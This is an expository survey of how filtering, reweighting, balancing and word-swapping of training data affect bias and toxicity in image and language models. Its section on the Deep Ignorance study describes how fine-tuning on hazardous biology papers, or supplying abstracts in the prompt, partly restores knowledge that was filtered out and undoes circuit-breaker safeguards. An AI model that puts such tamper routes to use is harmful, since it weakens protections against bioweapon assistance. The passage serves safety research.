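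The audit's most striking figures are for Central America. C4's list flagged 99.3% of sentences that mentioned the region, Qwen3Guard flagged 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%. The paper does not report how many sentences or documents these rates are based on, only that every region in the analysis had at least 50 sentences. Rates this close to 100% could easily come from a few pages that repeat the same sexual advertisement. Without a page count, the figures cannot support a general claim about how these systems treat Central Americans.

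The audit's findings on agreement are more solid. Agreement between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.60. Llama Guard's agreement was 0.34 with MD-Judge and 0.30 with Qwen3Guard. C4's word list reached about 0.50 with MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, while the other filters agreed only weakly with any guardrail. Oddly, a modern language model can agree better with a list of rude words than with classifiers trained to detect abuse. This may be because sexual content is the one kind of harm that nearly everyone's definition includes.

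Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of harm. Among 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, each guardrail classified between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for privacy or intellectual property, which none of the filters is designed to detect. Three quarters of MD-Judge's fell under toxicity and the portrayal of groups, which most of the filters are designed to detect. Guardrails also make mistakes, so not all of the sentences they flagged are harmful.

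The team also had people read 500 of the sentences and say whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter had flagged and 91.3% of those that a guardrail had flagged. Dolma's classifier, for example, had flagged a sentence describing how a doctor examines a wart. Taken at face value, the first figure means that the filters' precision was below 12%. But there were only two readers, both linguistics students, and the team had chosen many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The sample therefore had a smaller share of clear cases, where every system flags something vile, than the data as a whole, so the real precision is probably higher.

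The readers agreed with each other only moderately (kappa = 0.46), and their reasons show why. The reason for removing one advertisement for sexual services was that it objectified sex workers, but a reader wanted to keep a similar one because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. Both are understandable views about what a model should learn from, and better classifiers would not resolve the disagreement.

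### The case for filtering

People who defend filters can accept most of this and still think filters are worthwhile. Soldaini and colleagues give the usual reason, that a model should produce less toxic text if it has seen less. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) gave six models the openings of web passages, cut off where a harmful continuation was likely. Even when the opening was harmless, about 10% of the continuations were toxic. The study did not compare models trained with and without filtering, so it doesn't show how much filters would reduce the problem.

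Defenders also argue that it is easier to withhold text than to make a model unlearn it. A curator can delete a page in a moment, but once a model has trained on it, what the model learned is hard to find and delete because the model is opaque. Post-training may suppress that material without removing it. On this view, losing some harmless pages is acceptable, particularly when the web supplies more text than a developer can use. The argument is fair for the nurse's page, since a model can learn the same advice elsewhere, but it is less convincing for a dialect or a subject that is already rare.

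Even crude filters remove much of their main target. Mendu and colleagues used GPT-4o to label a million pages each from Common Crawl and C4. Sexual harm fell from 2.2% of pages in Common Crawl to 0.5% in C4, and harmful pages of all kinds fell from 4.1% to 2.1%, though C4's other cleaning steps may have contributed. Hateful or violent pages rose from 0.2% to 0.3%. Estimates of how much harmful text remains depend heavily on the definition. The classifier in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) counts a document as toxic if any sentence in it is, and it labeled 5.75% of C4 documents toxic.

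Better filters are possible. Mendu and colleagues distinguish toxic pages from "topical" ones, which discuss a harmful subject without promoting it, so that a filter could keep the nurse's page and discard pornography. Two experts labelled 491 web pages this way and agreed fairly well. Perspective caught 51% of the toxic pages. GPT-4o with detailed instructions caught 79%, and 87% of the pages it flagged were toxic. It caught 87% of toxic pages for sexual harm but 61% for hate and violence, where it had trouble with pages that only reported what a hateful person had said.

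The second premise of the argument for curation was that people, or programs they build, can recognise the data responsible for a behaviour. They can often recognise explicit sexual text, but they recognise hate less reliably, and there is no fixed answer for text that people disagree about. Filters for such text are not designed to detect most of what makes a model biased. A sentence in which a nurse is "she" and an engineer is "he" is not toxic, obscene or badly written, so even a perfect toxicity filter would keep it. Filtering can accidentally reduce or increase such skews, as it did when OpenAI filtered the training images for its generator DALL·E 2. A developer who wants particular proportions has to measure them in the filtered data and adjust them.

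## Reweighting and balancing the data that remain

OpenAI had to make such an adjustment in 2022, while preparing DALL·E 2. It trained classifiers to find violent and sexual images among hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, and set them to favour recall over precision. The filters removed roughly 5% of the data, and most of what they removed did not break the company's content rules.

To check the effect of filtering, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on all the images and one on the filtered set. For the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on all the images drew more men than women, and the copy trained on the filtered set drew almost only men. Filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and the word "man" only 6% less frequent. OpenAI suggested that the data may show women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that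 the classifiers may also have been biased.

The word counts explain only part of the change. If the two words had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up 48% of the mentions afterward. Either the filters removed an unusually large share of pictures of female executives, or the model amplified a small skew.

### Restoring the original proportions

OpenAI used an example of cat and dog photos to explain its remedy. Suppose a dataset has 100 photos of each, and a filter removes half of the cats and three quarters of the dogs. That leaves 50 cats and 25 dogs, and a model trained on them will generate too many cats. Counting each dog photo twice during training restores the balance.

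With real images, nobody knows in advance which categories the filter has thinned out. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier on equal numbers of images from the unfiltered and filtered sets, to predict which set an image came from. Let *u* be the share of the unfiltered set that looks like a given image, and *f* the share of the filtered set. Then

P(unfiltered | image) = *u*/(*u* + *f*) and P(filtered | image) = *f*/(*u* + *f*).

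Each image's weight is *u*/*f*, where *u* is its type's share of the data before filtering and *f* is that type's share afterwards. Weighting restores the type's original share, since *f* × *u*/*f* = *u*. Dogs made up 1/2 of the photos before filtering and 1/3 afterwards, so their weight is 1.5. Cats went from 1/2 to 2/3, so their weight is 0.75, and each dog photo counts twice as much as each cat photo.

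The method fails if the classifier is too accurate. If it learned exactly which photos the filter removes, reweighting would have no effect because all the surviving photos would get the same weight. Each was one of 200 photos and is now one of 75, so its weight would be 75/200, or 0.375, whether it showed a cat or a dog. The classifier has to recognise dogs without distinguishing the particular dog photos the filter would remove, so that the surviving ones can represent those that are missing. OpenAI used a very simple classifier built on a small CLIP model.

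After more training with these weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one. In the weighted data, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values. But the weights only restore the original skew. The unfiltered model already drew more men than women as CEOs, and OpenAI explicitly left that bias out of the project's scope.

For the next version, OpenAI loosened its broad filters and added narrower ones, partly to keep more images of women, according to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). In an early trial, the people in the generated images were mostly white, young and female. This time OpenAI had ChatGPT rewrite vague prompts to ask for a wider range of people, which sometimes added people to scenes that should have had none. Correcting a system from outside can be more practical than changing its data or retraining it. *Training-Free Debiasing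 of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (2026) points out that rebalancing and fine-tuning require access to the training data or the weights, and often cost a lot.

### Balancing towards a target

Correcting the original skew requires a target. Take the 1,000 images used earlier to illustrate the two measures of bias, and suppose a developer wants equal numbers of women and men, with every occupation equally common in both groups. The simplest way is to discard images at random from whichever group is larger in each row:

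| | Women | Men | Share of women kept | Share of men kept | Left in each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 20 | 120 | 100% | 17% | 20 |
| Nurses | 60 | 30 | 50% | 100% | 30 |
| Other | 320 | 450 | 100% | 71% | 320 |

Representation bias and association bias are now both zero. The developer has lost 260 images, including five sixths of the male engineers, and engineers have fallen from 14% of the dataset to about 5%.

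Alabdulmohsin and colleagues wrote an algorithm that does this for many groups and attributes at once. It gives each example a weight *q* between 0 and 1, which is the probability of keeping it, and looks for weights such that

E[*q*(*s*ₖ − πₖ)] ≈ 0 and E[*q*(*s*ₖ − πₖ)*y*ᵣ] ≈ 0

for every group *k* and attribute *r*. The first condition brings each group to its target share. Together with the first, the second makes each attribute equally common inside and outside the group. Among the weights that satisfy both, the algorithm prefers the most even ones, and if no weights satisfy every condition it settles for a compromise. In the study it kept about 90% of the data.

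The team balanced perceived gender and removed its correlation with occupation, using labels from both the images and the captions. In a second version of the data, they also removed the correlation between gender and 42 proxies, things that could link gender to an occupation indirectly, as a cockpit might link pilots to men. They used a language model to produce the list, which includes briefcases, helmets and sewing.

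### What balancing did to CLIP

The researchers trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image-caption pairs. They trained some on only one version of the data and switched others between the original and balanced data after 10% or 90% of training, which showed how quickly a model picks up or loses a bias.

To measure representation bias, the team tested whether each model matched "man" or "woman" more closely to 8,000 general photographs. Few of these showed people, so an unbiased model should have had no preference on average. Balancing the data reduced the preference, and the data used last in training had the most effect, even if they made up only a tenth of the training. A developer can therefore reduce this bias by fine-tuning an existing model on balanced data, though later training on skewed data would bring it back.

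The team measured association bias by how much better occupation names fitted pictures of one gender than the other. This bias, by contrast, changed gradually with how long a model trained on balanced data, whether that training came first or last. A short period of fine-tuning therefore does little to reduce it, and the researchers recommend balancing the data from the start.

Removing the proxies' correlation with gender further reduced the models' general preference for "man" or "woman", especially in models with large internal representations and plenty of data. But it made association bias worse than when only gender and occupation were balanced. The algorithm probably couldn't satisfy all the extra conditions at once, so it lost some of the balance between gender and occupation. The team also warns that balancing an incomplete list of proxies can strengthen an indirect link, and nobody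 can be sure that a list is complete.

Balancing tended to make the models better at classifying images but made them worse at matching images to captions. Both effects came from having fewer people in the data. Balancing had removed about a quarter of the objects that a detection program labelled "adult". Standard classification tests contain few people, while over 40% of the captions in a common matching test mention them. Discarding images of people at random, without balancing, produced the same pattern. Replacing words such as "she" in captions with neutral ones kept the images and largely avoided the problem.

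Better data and a better model also helped. The team trained SigLIP, a newer relative of CLIP, on ten billion examples after removing pairs whose caption did not fit the image. With balancing, accuracy on the ImageNet classification test rose from 77.0% to 77.5%, and one retrieval score rose from 86.0% to 87.1%. To test for bias, the team showed the model a man and a woman and asked which one had a given occupation. For the most skewed occupation, balancing reduced the gap between the genders from 38.8 to 29.9 percentage points on one set of faces, and from 38.2 to 33.7 on another. A gap of 29.9 points means the model still picked one gender about 65% of the time, even after balancing.

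### When the groups really differ

For programs that make yes-or-no predictions, a common method gives each record the weight

*w* = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome),

which makes group and outcome independent in the weighted data. In the hiring example, managers hired 20 of the 100 applicants who mentioned a women's club or college and 40 of the other 100. Half the applicants belong to each group, and 30% of all applicants were successful. The weight of a successful applicant who mentioned a women's club or college is 0.5 × 0.3/0.1 = 1.5, and that of a successful applicant who did not is 0.5 × 0.3/0.2 = 0.75. Both groups now have 30 weighted hires out of 100, so the model scores both at 0.3.

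That is an improvement if the applicants were equally qualified, but it can do harm if the groups really differ. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated an illness that affected 13.5% of a minority and 10% of the majority, with every case correctly recorded. The minority made up a fifth of the population. Reweighting raised the share of the minority's cases that the model missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the minority. The gap between the groups' miss rates narrowed, but about three quarters of that narrowing came from missing more of the minority's cases.

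The weights pull each group's predicted risk towards the overall average. A large group mostly determines that average, so a small group's predicted risk moves further. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points in all six types of model that Ionescu and colleagues tried, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the harm. The researchers used simulations with tidy data, and they stress that reweighting may help if the records have label bias because doctors missed many of a group's cases. Before choosing weights, a developer needs to know whether a difference in the data reflects the world or the way people recorded it.

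### Generating missing examples

Discarding and reweighting both work poorly when a group has very few examples. Giving ten photographs a weight of 100 makes them count for more without adding variety. A developer can instead generate new examples, and medical researchers have tried this for patients who rarely appear in collections of scans.

How synthetic images are used in training makes a large difference. In *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026), mixing synthetic images with real ones gave a score of 0.157 for the worst-served demographic group, while pretraining on a balanced synthetic set and then fine-tuning on real images gave 0.524. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Synthetic sets that copied the real mix of patients did worse than balanced ones, no matter how much real data the team added afterwards.

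The generator, however, also learns from data in which the group is rare. *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026) notes that the remedy depends on generating images equally well for every group. *Toward Calibrated, Fair, and accurate Deepfake Detection* (2026) reviews work on detecting faked videos and reports that synthetic faces are less varied than real ones, and that detectors can learn the quirks of the generator. A fairness gain measured on synthetic faces may therefore disappear on real footage.

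### Swapping words

A developer can make new text examples by editing old ones. Counterfactual data augmentation replaces words for one group with words for another, so that "He is a software developer" becomes "She is a software developer". The developer can keep both sentences or only the new one.

Even pronouns need care, because "her" can correspond to "him" or "his". *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026), which applies swaps to a model's answers during training, uses fixed rules that change "her" to "him" after a verb such as "gave" and to "his" in most other places. It also swaps "black" and "white", except in phrases such as "Black Friday", "White House" and "white wine".

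Rules like these cannot check whether the new sentence makes sense. Swapping the gender in "The lady is pregnant" gives "The man is pregnant". In a real sentence that fondly mentioned young fans, a program balancing age groups changed "especially the kids" to "especially the over-70s".

A language model can make more natural changes than plain word swapping. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports that, in small models pretrained from scratch on altered text, rewriting by a language model reduced bias more than swapping did, probably because it produced more varied text and covered race as well as gender. Swapping also works on models that handle both images and text, though the gain can be small. *Freeze and Reveal* (2025) reports that it cut the gender gap by 6%.

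### A complete pipeline for text

The most detailed recent test of these methods on text comes from Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation*. They used 50 million tokens of web pages, news and Wikipedia, and built a pipeline with four steps:

1. A language model proposes words that refer to each group, and a person checks the list.
2. A program counts those words to measure representation bias.
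3. Two language models look for stereotypes, and the program deletes the strongest ones.
4. The program swaps words from overrepresented groups for words from underrepresented ones.

Only 28% of the gendered words in the text were female, a representation bias of 0.216 against a target of one half. The team compared plain swapping with a careful version that skips sentences about politics or history and has a language model choose the new word and check the result. One person then judged 100 sentences for each method, counting an unchanged sentence as correct if a swap would have spoiled it.

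| | Bias removed, plain | Bias removed, careful | Correct decisions, plain | Correct decisions, careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 44% | 63% | 40% | 77% |
| Age | 85% | 6% | 23% | 78% |
| Religion | 47% | 7% | 6% | 46% |

The careful version works well for gender because many sentences mention it only in passing, through a pronoun. Writers seldom mention someone's age or religion unless it matters to the story, so most swaps spoil the sentence and the program rejects them. With plain swapping, a developer could report an 85% reduction in age bias for a dataset where most of the decisions were wrong. The stereotype detector also wrongly flagged some sentences, including "he's a muslim somali immigrant."

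Görge and colleagues then fine-tuned three existing language models on the cleaned text to see whether they became less biased. Earlier studies had often compared such a model only with the original, untouched one. This team also fine-tuned each model on unaltered text, which separates the effect of the cleaning from that of any further training. These are the results for the largest model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights:

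| Test | Original model | Unaltered text | Plain swapping | Careful swapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedditBias (best: 0) | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.41 | −1.55 |
| CrowS-Pairs (best: 0.5) | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.631 | 0.625 |
| BBQ (best: 0) | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| HONEST (lower is better) | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.117 | 0.121 |
| Female share, stereotypically male jobs | 21% | 20% | 64% | 47% |
| Female share, stereotypically female jobs | 71% | 60% | 85% | 74% |

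The models trained on cleaned text did better than the original model on all four standard bias tests. But the model trained on unaltered text did better still on three of them, so the improvement can't be attributed to the cleaning. Results for the two smaller models were also mixed. The fine-tuning set had only 18.7 million tokens, which may be too few to undo what a model learned in pretraining.

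The last two rows come from a simpler test, in which the models completed sentences such as "The engineer is a" and "The nurse is a". Cleaning had a clear effect here. With careful swapping, the female share rose to nearly one half for stereotypically male jobs, but it also rose for jobs that the model already gave mostly to women, because the program only turned male words into female ones.

Careful swapping also weakened the association between gender and occupation, although the overshoot partly hides this because the output became more female overall. The female share differed by 40 percentage points between the two kinds of job after training on unaltered text, and by 27 after careful swapping. In the two smaller models, the gap fell from 53 to 36 points and from 55 to 30. The researchers expect that keeping both versions of each sentence would reduce such associations more, but they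 did not test it.

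## What changing the training data does to the finished model

Görge and colleagues used a small amount of cleaned text to try to correct models that had already learned stereotypes. If stereotypes come from the pretraining data, changing that data might work better. It would also test the third premise of the argument for curation, that removing or reweighting the data that causes a behaviour removes the behaviour. Such tests are rare because every change to the data requires training another model from scratch.

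### When stereotypes appear

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, published in November 2026, examines more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Most come from OLMo 2 and from Pythia, an older family of open models. The team used two tests made of sentence pairs, in which one sentence fits a stereotype and the other goes against it. For example, one sentence calls Italy full of lazy people, and its partner replaces "lazy" with "diligent". The tests were the revised version of CrowS-Pairs, with 1,677 pairs covering ten kinds of bias, and part of StereoSet, with 2,106 pairs covering four.

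A pair counts as stereotyped if

log P(stereotyped sentence)/length > log P(other sentence)/length,

where P is the probability the model gives to the sentence. Suppose the sentences are 45 and 49 characters long, and a model gives them log-probabilities of −45.0 and −53.9. That comes to −1.00 and −1.10 per character, so the pair counts as stereotyped. The bias score is the percentage of pairs that do. A score of 50% means that the model favours the stereotype half the time, and a narrow preference counts as much as a strong one.

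These are the CrowS-Pairs scores for the version of OLMo 2 with a billion weights:

| Point in training | All pairs | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1 | 56.9 | 52.6 | 20.7 |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9 | 59.7 | 55.5 | 34.2 |
| 6.8% of pretraining | 58.1 | 63.4 | 58.5 | 43.2 |
| End of pretraining | 59.7 | 64.7 | 59.4 | 43.2 |
| End of post-training | 59.7 | 65.6 | 56.3 | 44.1 |

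The overall score rose by 13.6 points during pretraining, with 12 of them coming in the first 6.8%, by which point the model had already processed about 270 billion tokens. The score rose as the model got better at predicting text in general. Across checkpoints, the correlation between CrowS-Pairs scores and scores on a test of predicting the last word of a passage was between 0.89 and 0.96, depending on the stretch of pretraining examined.

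The untrained model in the first row has learned no stereotypes, yet it scored 21% on religion, not the 50% meant to indicate no bias. It gives nearly the same probability to every token, so its choices probably depend on how the sentences split into tokens. Because 50% is an imperfect baseline, the change in score during training is more informative than the score itself. The final 44% for religion doesn't show that the model is biased in favour of religious minorities.

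### Stereotypes and word counts

The researchers suspected that models learn stereotypes in the same way as they learn grammar and facts, by picking up which words tend to occur together. To test this, they counted how often the two key words of each sentence, such as "Italy" and "lazy", appeared within 40 words of each other in samples of the pretraining text. They adjusted for how common each word was, using a measure called pointwise mutual information:

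PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [P(*u*, *v*) / (P(*u*) P(*v*))].

Suppose "lazy" appears near "Italy" 16 times and "diligent" twice, but "lazy" is four times as common as "diligent" in the whole corpus. The association with "lazy" is only twice as strong as the association with "diligent", and the difference in PMI is log₂ 2 = 1. The team calculated this difference for every pair and compared it with the model's preference, controlling for word frequency and sentence length.

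Before training there was no positive correlation. From step 2,000 onwards, about 0.1% of the way through OLMo 2's pretraining, the positive correlation was consistently significant on both tests and in both families of models, and it stayed fairly stable through the rest of training. This supports the first premise, that the behaviour comes from the data. As with LAION-400M, though, a correlation can't show how much a given change to the data would achieve.

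The early plateau also doesn't prove that a model's stereotypes become fixed, because more data of the same kind wouldn't be expected to change associations the model has already learned. A developer who switched to balanced text after 7% of pretraining might still reduce the bias, as happened with association bias in CLIP when the balanced data came last.

### What post-training leaves in place

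OLMo 2's overall score was the same before and after post-training, but its score for race fell by about three points. To find out whether the stereotypes inside the model had changed, researchers used activation patching. They added noise to the representation of the word for the group, such as "Italy", which weakened the model's preference for the stereotype. They then restored the original activity at one point in the network at a time and measured how much of the preference came back.

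In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, much the same points mattered before and after post-training. The team also copied the first-layer activity for the group's name from each model before post-training into the same model after it, and the other way round. The copied activity worked almost exactly as well as the model's own. On a scale where 1 means the whole preference came back, the difference was never more than 0.024. The strength of the preferences changed modestly and in no consistent direction. For stereotypes about professions, the strength rose by 14% in OLMo 2 and 10% in Qwen2.5, but appeared to fall by 9% in Llama 3.2.

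*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) also suggests that pretraining shapes a model's biases more than fine-tuning does. The researchers studied 32 cognitive biases, which are errors of judgement such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own fine-tuning data and on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination. Models that shared their pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared their fine-tuning data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

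But fine-tuning also had an effect. Before it, OLMo showed no tendency to reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions or accept invalid ones with believable conclusions. Afterwards, it scored 0.53 for this bias on the test with invalid arguments, where the maximum is 1. The pretrained models also differed in design, so the experiment doesn't show that pretraining data alone caused the similarity.

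Post-training can change a model's answers, and neither study implies otherwise. Gadhia and colleagues found that post-training tripled the odds that Olmo 3 would make a worker in a story a woman. The sentence-pair tests measure which of two given sentences a model assigns the higher probability, and a model can keep its old associations while learning to write differently. A user who reads the stories would notice the change, but someone who later fine-tunes the model or uses it to score text may still run into the old associations.

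### Twenty-five data recipes

If stereotypes come from pretraining data, different data should produce different stereotypes. The team compared 25 models from a collection called DataDecide, each with a billion weights and 100 billion tokens of training. The models differ in their data recipe, meaning the choice of sources and filters. These are some of the overall bias scores:

| Data recipe | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
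|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | 56.2 | 61.0 |
| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.3 | 60.4 |
| Falcon web text and Common Crawl | 56.1 | 61.7 |
| The same, best 10% by a quality classifier | 59.8 | 63.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline (filtered web text) | 59.2 | 61.9 |
| The same, best 10% by that quality classifier | 57.3 | 62.9 |
| DCLM-Baseline, best 10% by an educational classifier | 55.4 | 60.3 |
| DCLM-Baseline, best 3% by the educational classifier | 52.0 | 60.0 |

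Leaving out Reddit hardly changed the total scores, but scores for individual categories moved in both directions. Gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests. Race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests, so a developer who used only one could conclude that Reddit makes a model more racist or less racist, depending on the test. Mixing corpora also had unpredictable effects. A model trained on 75% DCLM-Baseline and 25% Dolma scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than a model trained on either corpus alone.

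The quality classifier raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 points on one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 on the other. The score also varies by chance, because training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, both set by a number called the seed. The team tested ten Pythia models that differed only in their seed, and their scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.21 points. Two such models will typically differ by about 1.21 × √2, or 1.7 points. A change of seed could therefore produce a fall of about 1.85 points, while the rise of 3.70 is roughly twice that.

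Scores for particular kinds of bias are even less stable. The score for physical appearance varied by 19.4 points between seeds. That category has only 72 pairs, so 14 different answers can produce a gap that large.

Across all the recipes, the standard deviation was 1.77 points on CrowS-Pairs and 1.14 on StereoSet, compared with 1.21 and 0.84 across the seeds. Judging by the variances (the squares of these figures), chance alone could account for about half of the variation between recipes. This is a rough estimate, because the Pythia models are less than half the size of the DataDecide models and were trained on a different corpus. The study used only one seed per recipe, so it can't directly separate the effect of the recipe from chance.

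The educational classifier had the clearest effect. Keeping the best 10% of DCLM-Baseline lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.8 points, and keeping the best 3% lowered it by 7.2. The stricter version scored 52.0%, with a margin of error that includes 50%, so it showed no clear preference for stereotypes on that test. But it still scored 60.0% on StereoSet, and no recipe came close to 50% on both tests.

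### Does debiasing belong in pretraining?

The team concludes that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, because post-training changes so little. Yet changing the pretraining data didn't remove the bias either. These results are compatible, but they support the conclusion less than it first seems. The pretraining recipes varied sources and quality filters that weren't chosen to reduce bias, and the post-training was ordinary rather than designed to remove these particular stereotypes. The study therefore shows that bias survives routine changes at both stages, but not which stage would be better for a deliberate attempt to remove it.

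*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* reports attempts to reduce bias during pretraining, using models small enough to train in about 30 hours on one chip. The training corpus has about 100 million words, and 3.39% of its sentences are toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences clearly lowered the average bias score on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt the model's language skills just as much but did not lower bias as much. Having a language model rewrite the toxic sentences helped surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewriting introduced new biases.

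Removing toxic text reduces stereotypes, probably because hateful text repeats insulting stereotypes more often than other text does. Many of the test sentences are insulting, like the one about lazy Italians, although a sentence can fit a stereotype without being toxic.

The researchers also added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence with a gendered word. This reduced bias much more than duplicating random sentences did, and the result held across four seeds. So changing pretraining data can reduce measured bias in small models. However, these models fill in missing words instead of writing text, and the researchers say promising methods still need testing on larger models.

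### Removing a subject altogether

Filtering has worked much better for keeping knowledge out of models. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tried to build open-weight models that couldn't help anyone make a biological weapon. Developers usually train a finished model to refuse such requests, but anyone who downloads the weights can train it to stop refusing. The team instead filtered the training data so that the model wouldn't learn the material.

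Researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, changing only the data. Their filter used a list of terms taken from 24,453 scientific papers on hazardous biology. The strong version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.4% of the main pretraining data. The weak version did the same, except that in the last 50 billion tokens it kept flagged documents that a classifier labeled harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

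The test, WMDP-Bio, covers background knowledge that is relevant to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself. Each question has four answer options, and always picking the longest one gives a score of 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, models rated each answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the same work, reports slightly lower general knowledge with the strong filter and no notable loss with the weak one.

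The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the hazardous biology papers, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models improved but still did worse than the unfiltered model. For comparison, the team tested circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. A small amount of the same fine-tuning undid it. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text undid it, though the filtered models learned nothing about the forbidden subject from that text.

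The filtered models could still use information in the prompt. When it included the abstract of a relevant paper, they answered questions about the paper nearly as well as the unfiltered model, so an attacker with a search engine could supply much of what the filter removed. Circuit breaking did prevent models from using information supplied this way, which makes the two methods complementary, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a prompt like this together.

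O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a great obstacle, since the attack took about 17 hours on two chips. They think good data would be harder to get than computing power, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. The models were also weak by current standards. Even the unfiltered one got only about half the questions right on the standard test, and a much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

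Adding false information worked no better than filtering alone. The researchers had a language model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors, then mixed the false versions into the last part of training. Fine-tuning the filtered models on these false papers often raised their test scores. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough about the subject's style to guess better.

### Why a stereotype is harder to remove

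Nobody has run the same experiment on a stereotype and a scientific subject, so any explanation of the difference is an inference. One likely reason is that gendered language is spread more widely through the data than biology terms are. Over 90% of documents contained fewer than two of the biology terms, so the team could delete all the others, including many harmless ones, and still keep most of the documents. Adding a swapped copy of every gendered sentence made the BabyLM corpus 59% larger, so deleting those sentences instead would have removed more than half of it.

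A model learns a stereotype from the proportions in its training data, whereas its knowledge of a subject depends on whether the text is there at all. If a filter deletes every document that explains a laboratory technique, the model has nothing to learn it from. But if three quarters of the sentences about engineers use "he" and the rest use "she", deleting half of all these sentences at random leaves the share of "he" at about three quarters. To reach one half, the developer would have to delete two thirds of the sentences with "he" and none of those with "she". Even then, the model might learn the association indirectly.

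O'Brien and colleagues offer a related explanation, which they also call speculative. They distinguish knowledge, which is precise and comes from a small part of the data, from propensities, such as being rude or going along with harmful requests. A propensity doesn't require any particular fact, so a model trained on text without insults could still produce one from words it learned elsewhere, such as "you", "are" and "stupid".

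Rarity alone doesn't seem to explain when filtering works. Openly toxic text is fairly rare, but filtering doesn't seem to remove toxic behaviour as effectively as it removed biology. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on text filtered for harmful content, and found that they were not consistently harder to fine-tune into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. The precision of what the model has to learn therefore probably matters as well as how widely it is spread. If so, we would expect a developer to be able to filter out an elaborate and rare falsehood about a small group, such as a particular conspiracy theory, but not a general tendency to describe that group with contempt.

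### Keeping toxic text on purpose

Some researchers think developers should leave some of the toxic text in the training data. This debate goes back at least to *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), for which Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion weights, on differently curated text. At the time, developers often said which filters they had used but rarely explained why they had chosen them or how the filters had affected the model.

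Longpre and colleagues found that the two common kinds of filter had opposite effects. Removing low-quality text made models better at answering questions, despite the smaller dataset, but also made them produce more toxic text. Removing toxic text reduced toxic output but made models worse at other tasks. This is partly because toxic text isn't necessarily low quality. Documents that a classifier rated as highly toxic had better text quality, on average, than the rest, and books scored high on both toxicity and quality. The researchers also tried removing the least toxic documents, which had specific benefits, and suggested that developers choose filters to suit the task.

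In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the developer plans to correct the model after training. They trained models with a billion weights on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% and trained two models at each level. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic.

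One of these was steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it writes. Researchers look for a direction in that activity that corresponds to toxicity, and push the model the other way. The table gives average toxicity on prompts about demographic groups, where 100 is the most toxic:

| Correction | C4 only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
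| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Without correction, the model trained partly on 4chan text was more toxic than the model trained only on C4, but it was less toxic with every kind of correction. With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, and it rose at higher percentages.

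The researchers' explanation is that a model trained on few toxic examples has no clear internal representation of toxicity. If the direction for toxicity overlaps with those for other concepts, steering the model away from toxicity disturbs those concepts too. In a toy model, a pattern overlapped less with others as its share of the training data grew. In the larger models, simple classifiers detected toxicity from internal activity about one percentage point more accurately, on average, when the training data included 4chan. The average gain was small, but the number of places in the network where classifiers were highly accurate also grew, and steering acts on those places.

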